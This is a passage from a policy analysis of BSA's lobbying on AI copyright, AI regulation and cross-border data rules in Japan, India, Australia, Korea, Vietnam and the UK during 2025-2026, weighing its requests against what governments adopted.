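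BSA had a better case on speculative requests. The publishers replied that gathering evidence before a lawsuit takes a lot of time and staff, and that answers under the code would help them decide which companies to pursue. Three newspapers had already sued the AI search company Perplexity. The Japan Intellectual Property Association, which represents companies on both sides, raised the more practical problem that a company expecting a lawsuit is unlikely to volunteer evidence against itself.

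### What changed, and who is exempt

On 18 August 2026 the secretariat explained its amendments to the panel, as recorded in the Cabinet Secretariat's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第13回）* (2026). It had added that the code was not legally binding and did not force companies to disclose information about safety or security. It had also excluded some contractors, pure researchers and systems built for a limited group. Under Principles 2 and 3, a company could now explain, giving the necessary grounds, that an answer was technically impossible. Officials told the panel that cost alone would not normally be enough.

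The Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency* illustrates the exclusion with an example. Corporation A offers a general-purpose AI system to the public, so the code applies to A. Corporation B licenses the system and adapts it for Corporation C's internal work, using C's data. B is exempt if the adapted system generates content only from that data. C is also exempt if it offers the adapted system as a chatbot only to its own customers. A company that adapts A's system for a whole industry would generally be covered, but only for the changes it made.

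Many of BSA's members do the kind of work B does, so this was a valuable change. BSA wanted the example to include prospective customers, such as people thinking of moving to a city who use the city hall's chatbot. BSA identified a real gap, but almost anyone can be a prospective customer, so the wider wording could have exempted chatbots open to the general public.

BSA made that request in a letter on 20 August, two days after the panel approved the amended draft in principle. In the letter, BSA credited its recommendations for the statements on binding force, trade secrets and security, and welcomed the narrower scope. The changes match its January requests. But by BSA's own account, companies already did not have to disclose trade secrets under the first draft, and a panel member said that two other Japanese industry bodies had raised concerns about scope and secrecy. BSA was probably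 one of several groups that influenced the text. The adopted code also omits the incentives in government projects.

BSA's August letter achieved much less. In it, BSA again asked Japan to remove Principles 2 and 3, arguing that the meaning of "necessary grounds" was unclear and that companies would have to hand over evidence before anyone had confirmed that the other side's claim was valid. BSA also urged Japan not to rush, citing a Californian disclosure bill that had stalled. Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data* (2026) reported that the government adopted the code on 25 August. The code kept both principles and included none of BSA's new wording. Companies are still to review their intellectual property policies at least once a year, not every five years as BSA had asked.

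The code has been in use since 26 October 2026, when the secretariat began accepting notifications from companies. Five filed on the first day, none of them BSA members, according to *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず* (春夏冬, 2026). Google follows Principle 1 but declined Principles 2 and 3, for reasons close to BSA's: models don't store web addresses, there is no reliable way to answer such requests, and answers could reveal trade secrets. ABEJA, a Japanese AI company, also declined, because it does not hold the addresses. SB Intuitions, another Japanese developer, agreed to answer both kinds of request within reasonable limits, so at least one company considers them workable.

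The secretariat does not review these explanations. BSA failed to get the two principles deleted, but its members can decline them, as Google did, if they say so publicly. The government has said it will revise the code based on how companies respond, and officials told the panel that legislation was possible if needed.

### India, Australia and Korea

In December 2025, a committee under the Indian government's industry department recommended a mandatory licence rather than an exception. Developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed, and copyright owners could not refuse. In return, developers would pay royalties based on their revenue to a central body, which would pass the money on to creators.

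BSA had asked the committee for an explicit text and data mining exception, arguing that relying on licences would be impractical and would leave models with narrower, more biased data. The objection about data does not apply to a licence that covers every lawfully accessed work. BSA's point about tracing outputs does not apply either, because a charge on revenue can be calculated without knowing which work influenced which answer, though dividing the money fairly among creators would still be difficult. The plan would give BSA's members access to works without permission, but they would have to pay creators, who would lose the right to refuse. Many creators value that right more than payment.

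Of the five governments, Australia's gave BSA the clearest refusal. In August 2025 its Productivity Commission, an independent advisory body, raised the idea of a text and data mining exception, and creators protested. The attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled it out in October. The government instead asked an expert group to look at licensing, including a possible paid collective scheme, an approach BSA had opposed in the UK.

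In Korea, BSA's main concern was mandatory disclosure. ET News' *BSA Releases Opinion About Improving the AI Copyright System* (2024) reported that copyright and civic groups wanted to require companies to disclose the sources of their training data. BSA replied that this would expose trade secrets and discourage investment, and that training does not harm copyright owners' interests.

The Korean government has since issued non-binding guidelines on how the existing fair use rule applies to AI training. Under that rule, courts weigh the purpose of the use, the kind of work, how much of it was used and the effect on its market. The guidelines create no duty to disclose, which suits BSA. But they don't give developers the certainty of an exception, and the market effect factor lets copyright owners argue in each case that AI is taking their customers.

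| Country | BSA's request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK | A broad exception (option 2), with no legally enforceable opt-out | Option 3 dropped as the preferred course in March 2026; option 2 not adopted |
| Japan | Keep Article 30-4 free of new limits; narrow the code and delete Principles 2 and 3 | Article 30-4 unchanged by the code; code narrowed, but both principles kept |
| India | An explicit exception instead of reliance on licences | Mandatory licence with royalties proposed in December 2025 |
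| Australia | An exception | Ruled out in October 2025; paid licensing under study |
| Korea | No duty to disclose the sources of training data | Non-binding fair use guidelines, with no such duty |

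## AI laws and cross-border data rules, 2025 to 2026

The copyright exception that BSA wanted from India was one of the requests in its Enterprise AI Adoption Agenda. BSA published a US version of the agenda in July 2025, and by November it also had versions for Japan, India and ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states. Most of the requests were old, but BSA had spent years telling governments how to limit the risks of AI, and now it was mainly telling them how to get more organisations to use it. Meanwhile, Korea, Japan, India and Australia were deciding how far to regulate AI, and Vietnam was drafting new limits on where companies may keep data.

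### The adoption agendas

BSA's *AI Global Adoption* page collects its policy agendas for different markets, which all have the same three pillars: talent, infrastructure and data, and governance. According to MLex's *Software trade group launches AI adoption policy recommendations for ASEAN* (2025), BSA asked South-East Asian governments to improve AI skills, improve access to cross-border data and cloud services, and take a risk-based approach to rules.

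BSA (2025) launched the more detailed Indian version in Delhi on 6 November. On skills, BSA wanted industry-specific training, AI academies at the national institutes of technology, and innovation hubs run with global software companies. On data, it wanted the government to open its non-sensitive datasets, allow text and data mining, and lift restrictions on sending data abroad. According to Singh's *The three pillars to a 500 billion AI future*, BSA also asked for an end to data localisation. On governance, BSA wanted rules aimed at high-risk uses, one policy across all ministries, and a privacy law that supports the use of personal data in AI training.

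Better training and open government data would help India no matter who supplies the software. Other items would more directly create customers for BSA's members, such as the requests that the government buy more AI tools and move its services to the cloud.

BSA launched a global version at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The guests included a US undersecretary of commerce and S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, according to CIO&Leader's *Enterprise Software Leaders Lead AI Adoption Discussion at AI Impact Summit* (2026). The timing suited BSA. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes the summit as a shift in the global agenda from AI safety towards adoption and development.

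### Where the $500 billion comes from

At the Indian launch, BSA's chief executive, Victoria Espinel, said that faster adoption "means adding over $500 billion to India's economy over the next decade". BSA credited the figure to NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank.

NITI Aayog's *AI for Viksit Bharat* (2025) projects that India's GDP would reach $6.6 trillion in 2035 at the current growth rate of 5.7% a year, and $8.3 trillion at the 8% rate the government aspires to. It estimates that faster adoption of AI across industries could close 30–35% of this $1.7 trillion gap, or $510–595 billion.

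The figure is the extra output in 2035 alone, although Espinel's wording could be taken for a total over ten years. NITI Aayog wrote that adoption could "potentially" close that share of the gap, but Espinel presented this as certain. Outlook Business noted that the gains depend on assumptions about adoption and policy. McKinsey, which advises companies on AI, supplied analysis for the report. Ruchi Gupta of the Future of India Foundation, quoted in AI Spectrum India's *NITI Aayog's New AI Report Projects $600 Billion GDP Boost by 2035*, called the result lopsided because industry dominated the expert council. She also thought the report did too little to work out how India would retrain displaced workers.

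Even if the estimate is right, it covers adoption as a whole and doesn't measure how much any of BSA's requests would contribute. Some of NITI Aayog's suggestions conflict with BSA's positions. It suggested that India consider investing in "sovereign infrastructure", and that carmakers be required to share anonymised data from 20–25% of new vehicles each year. BSA had told India in 2022 not to force companies to share data.

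### Korea and Japan

Korea's AI Basic Act was in force by July 2026. BSA's *APAC Tech Policy Enters Complex Phase* (2026) calls Korea the first jurisdiction after the EU to pass a comprehensive national AI law. BSA filed comments on the act in March 2025 and recommended amendments that October. According to BSA, a grace period now suspends penalties for violating many of the act's provisions, and work has begun to revise its definitions and obligations so they don't hold back innovation.

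Both developments suit BSA, but they also suit every company the act covers, including Korean ones, so they are poor evidence that BSA's filings caused them. The grace period is a limited gain, since it delays the penalties but leaves the duties in place.

Japan's AI Promotion Act is much lighter. BSA describes it as a flexible law designed to promote innovation, and CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains* similarly describes a "soft-law approach" that stresses international interoperability. Much of the detail is in the AI Basic Plan, a government strategy without the force of law. BSA commented twice before the Cabinet approved the first plan in December 2025. The Cabinet approved a second plan on 14 July 2026.

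The government published its draft of the second plan on Friday 19 June and closed the consultation on Tuesday 23 June. BSA (2026) complained that this left too little time to consult its members, and asked for at least 30 days in future. The complaint is fair, because three working days is hardly enough for a trade association with an office in Tokyo, and a small consumer group would have found it harder still. BSA's letter is unlikely to have changed the plan much, since it is dated 10 July, more than two weeks after the deadline and four days before the Cabinet approved the plan.

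BSA repeated its request for separate duties for developers, integrators and deployers. It also wanted foreign suppliers to have an equal chance of selling to the state. The draft described GENAI, an AI system the Japanese government developed for its staff, as an embodiment of AI sovereignty, and promoted the use of Japanese models in it. BSA asked for "technology-neutral" purchasing that would let agencies combine GENAI with outside products and choose between domestic and foreign products based on performance.

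Japan has its own scheme, ISMAP, for assessing cloud services sold to government. BSA asked Japan to stop repeating checks that international certifications already cover, since the duplication adds cost but little security.

Elsewhere in the letter, BSA was less neutral about technology. It suggested that Japan could require publicly funded construction projects to use building information modelling (designing structures as shared digital models) or similar digital processes. BSA members Autodesk, Bentley Systems and Graphisoft sell software for this.

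### India and Australia

India has no general AI law, but it has issued rules that require visible labels on AI-generated content. BSA opposes these rules, arguing that they burden creators and toolmakers unreasonably and neglect better ways of showing where content came from. BSA wrote to the IT ministry about content authenticity in March 2026. It had already asked, in its Indian agenda, for an open industry standard that records a file's origin and later changes.

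Such a record can hold far more than a label, including which parts of a photograph someone edited, but it helps only if it survives copying and the viewer's app displays it. Someone who receives a faked video as a forwarded message may not see the record, whereas a visible label needs no special software. Labels are easy to crop out, so there is a good case for using both methods. BSA's point about the burden of labeling is stronger, because people would soon learn to ignore labels if every image with a minor AI edit had one.

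The Indian government's view on a dedicated AI law changed during 2026. BSA reported in July that India might now legislate, and expected a risk-based law. On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within 30 days. Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026) quotes him as saying that a law alone could not regulate AI and that industry would have to undertake "a bulk of these regulations". Two weeks later he said that AI's risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). The article notes that only months earlier the government had said it did not need a law covering all sectors.

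The consultation paper had still not appeared by 6 December. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry blamed the delay on developments in advanced models. If the ministry responds by adding duties for developers of those models, the law could look quite different from the risk-based rules BSA asks for, which focus on uses such as lending and hiring.

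India has done one thing BSA asked for. BSA's agenda had called for a whole-of-government approach, and in 2026 the IT ministry set up a group to coordinate AI policy across ministries and regulators. But the agenda cited a report by a government subcommittee, so officials already had the idea.

Australia decided against a general AI law and relies on existing laws and targeted measures. This is close to BSA's view that governments should legislate only where existing law leaves a gap. According to BSA, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, set up an Office of AI in July 2026 to coordinate work across departments. That work includes mandatory standards for AI data centres, privacy reform, a duty to be open about automated decisions, and a "digital duty of care" that would make companies build in safety. Each of these could bind BSA's members even without a general AI law. BSA wants the office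 to turn them into one predictable framework.

### The case for letting data cross borders

Suppose a bank in Hanoi uses an AI assistant from a foreign software company. When an employee asks about a customer's loan, the assistant sends the question and the customer's record to a model running on servers in Singapore. Security staff in a third country watch the system's logs for signs of an attack, so a single question moves data across two borders.

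If Vietnam required the record to stay in the country, the software company would have to run the model there, or the bank would have to do without the model. A large market can justify the cost of extra servers, but in a small one the company may charge more or not offer the product at all. BSA therefore argues that localisation hurts local businesses as well as foreign suppliers.

BSA argues that security defenders need to see a whole system at once. It told Japan that AI-enabled defence depends on cloud systems that provide "centralized visibility" and can respond automatically. A company that must keep each country's logs separate will find it harder to notice the same attacker in several countries. But a central data store is a more valuable target, and a government could let security logs leave the country while requiring medical records to stay.

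BSA was making the economic case well before the adoption agendas. In October 2022, it asked Australia to push for binding data rules in the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, a set of trade talks involving the US and Asian and Pacific countries (BSA, 2022). It wanted an "early harvest" of three commitments, ahead of the rest of the digital trade rules: no bans or restrictions on transferring data for business, no requirement to use local servers, and no customs duties on electronic transmissions.

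BSA accepted exceptions for a legitimate public purpose if they were necessary, did not discriminate and restricted transfers no more than required. The effect of these exceptions depends on who decides what is necessary. A binding agreement would require a government to justify its data rules to its trading partners as well as to its own courts and voters.

BSA supported the request with a World Bank estimate that countries would raise productivity by about 4.5% on average if they removed restrictive data policies. It also cited research by GSMA, which represents mobile operators, suggesting that localisation could eliminate 59–68% of the productivity and revenue gains from connected devices in the regions studied. Both findings support the general claim that restrictions cause economic harm, but neither measures the effect on AI, and an average across countries is little help in estimating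 the effect of a narrow rule, such as one for health records.

More recent work reaches similar conclusions. The OECD's *Transitioning ASEAN towards the AI era* treats trade policy as critical to the spread of AI because it affects access to technology, services and data. *Current Status of ASEAN Data Governance and Its Implications for the DEFA*, a study prepared with a regional digital trade agreement in mind, found that differences between national rules create extra compliance work and that some restrictions discourage investment. The first finding supports making national rules similar, but those rules could still be strict.

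BSA's position also has some support among governments. Damazo-Santos (2025) reported in *BSA CEO Victoria Espinel Warns Data and Cloud Restrictions Undermine ASEAN AI Adoption* that Espinel warned in October 2025 that ASEAN countries could stall their AI plans unless they eased limits on data and cloud services. In June 2026, Singaporean minister Josephine Teo named restrictive data policies and a narrow view of technological sovereignty as the two main threats to those plans, according to TechNode Global. Japan promotes "Data Free Flow with Trust", the idea that data should cross borders under safeguards that people can rely on, and BSA's July 2026 letter urged Japan to continue doing so.

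The UK has safeguards of this kind. Its privacy law lets personal data leave the country under certain conditions, so BSA had no general localisation rule to oppose. In August 2025, BSA asked the ICO, the data protection regulator, to keep every legal route for transfers available (BSA, 2025). These include standard agreements, binding rules within a corporate group, certifications, and "data bridges" to countries whose protection the UK considers adequate. BSA also asked for worked examples and for the UK to join fully in the Global CBPR system, an international certification scheme for companies that transfer personal data. BSA was asking for the conditions to be made easier to meet, which is compatible with strong privacy rules.

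### Vietnam's four tiers

Vietnam, by contrast, is moving to tighten its data rules. It already has laws on cybersecurity, personal data, data in general and AI, and in 2026 it was drafting another on data security. BSA, which filed comments on 5 August, says the draft would sort data into four tiers and add limits on transfers and requirements to keep data in the country. In some cases companies would also have to use domestic infrastructure and meet special encryption requirements.

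BSA's main objection to Vietnam's draft is that some duties would depend on "subjective or arbitrary criteria", such as the volume of data, rather than on an assessment of risk. Volume is a crude measure, since ten million temperature readings from factory machines are less sensitive than a list of 500 HIV patients. But it isn't arbitrary, because a leak of ten million customer records does more harm than a leak of 500 similar ones, and an inspector can count records more easily than check a company's own judgement of risk. Vietnam could keep volume as one test and also consider the kind of data.

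BSA also asked Vietnam to use the new law to merge its existing rules into a single framework. This would help both Vietnamese and foreign companies, and the government could keep all its protections.

### Does it matter where a supplier is from?

Governments have several reasons for wanting more domestic control over data and AI. Their regulators and police can access local servers more easily. NITI Aayog expects sovereign infrastructure to make India more resilient and help it keep more of the value AI creates. Japan's July 2026 plan calls for "open AI sovereignty", partly to avoid dependence on any single company or country.

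BSA argues that sovereignty depends on the ability to govern AI, and that rules based on location or local ownership are "neither necessary nor sufficient" to ensure it. It favours technical, contractual and organisational safeguards, and buying from several suppliers. How well these measures work depends on what a government is worried about.

| Risk | Local servers | Domestic supplier | Safeguards of the kind BSA favours |
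|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign authority orders the supplier to hand over data | Little help if the supplier is foreign | Helps, unless it also operates abroad | Encryption with keys that only the customer holds protects stored data, but a model usually has to read data to use it |
| A foreign government makes the supplier cut off service | Little help if the supplier is foreign | Helps, though its chips and models may be foreign | Several suppliers help if they come from different countries |
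| The supplier raises prices or fails | No help | Little help | Several suppliers help |
| Attackers break in | Little help | Little help | Security standards and fast patching help |

BSA is right that storing data locally is not enough to protect it. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order an American provider to produce data it controls, even if the servers are in Osaka. A rule that only requires local storage would cost Japan money and leave this risk in place.

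The same example counts against BSA's claim about ownership. The order covers the data in Osaka because the provider is American, and a contract with a Japanese ministry can't cancel the provider's duties under American law. Buying from several suppliers doesn't solve this if they are all American, as most of BSA's members are. The Japanese plan mentions dependence on a country as well as on a company, and BSA's advice deals much better with dependence on a company.

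At the Delhi summit, Brookings reported, the US government told partners they could build "sovereign" capabilities with American chips, cloud services and models. A country that did so could control its data and applications day to day but would still depend on Washington for the supply of hardware and updates.

Domestic suppliers have drawbacks too. A weaker local product may be less secure, and a protected supplier has less reason to improve. BSA's own principle of risk-based rules suggests a compromise. A government could require domestic control of the few systems it could not safely lose, such as those for defence or tax, and buy the rest on merit.

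India's IT ministry is preparing a Sovereign Cloud Framework, which BSA expects to affect how the government classifies its workloads and where it runs them. BSA is asking for a risk-based framework that keeps foreign products available. IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said in October that the government would draw up a list of the only companies allowed to bid for its AI projects. BSA's members will need to be on that list to bid, even if the framework allows foreign cloud services.
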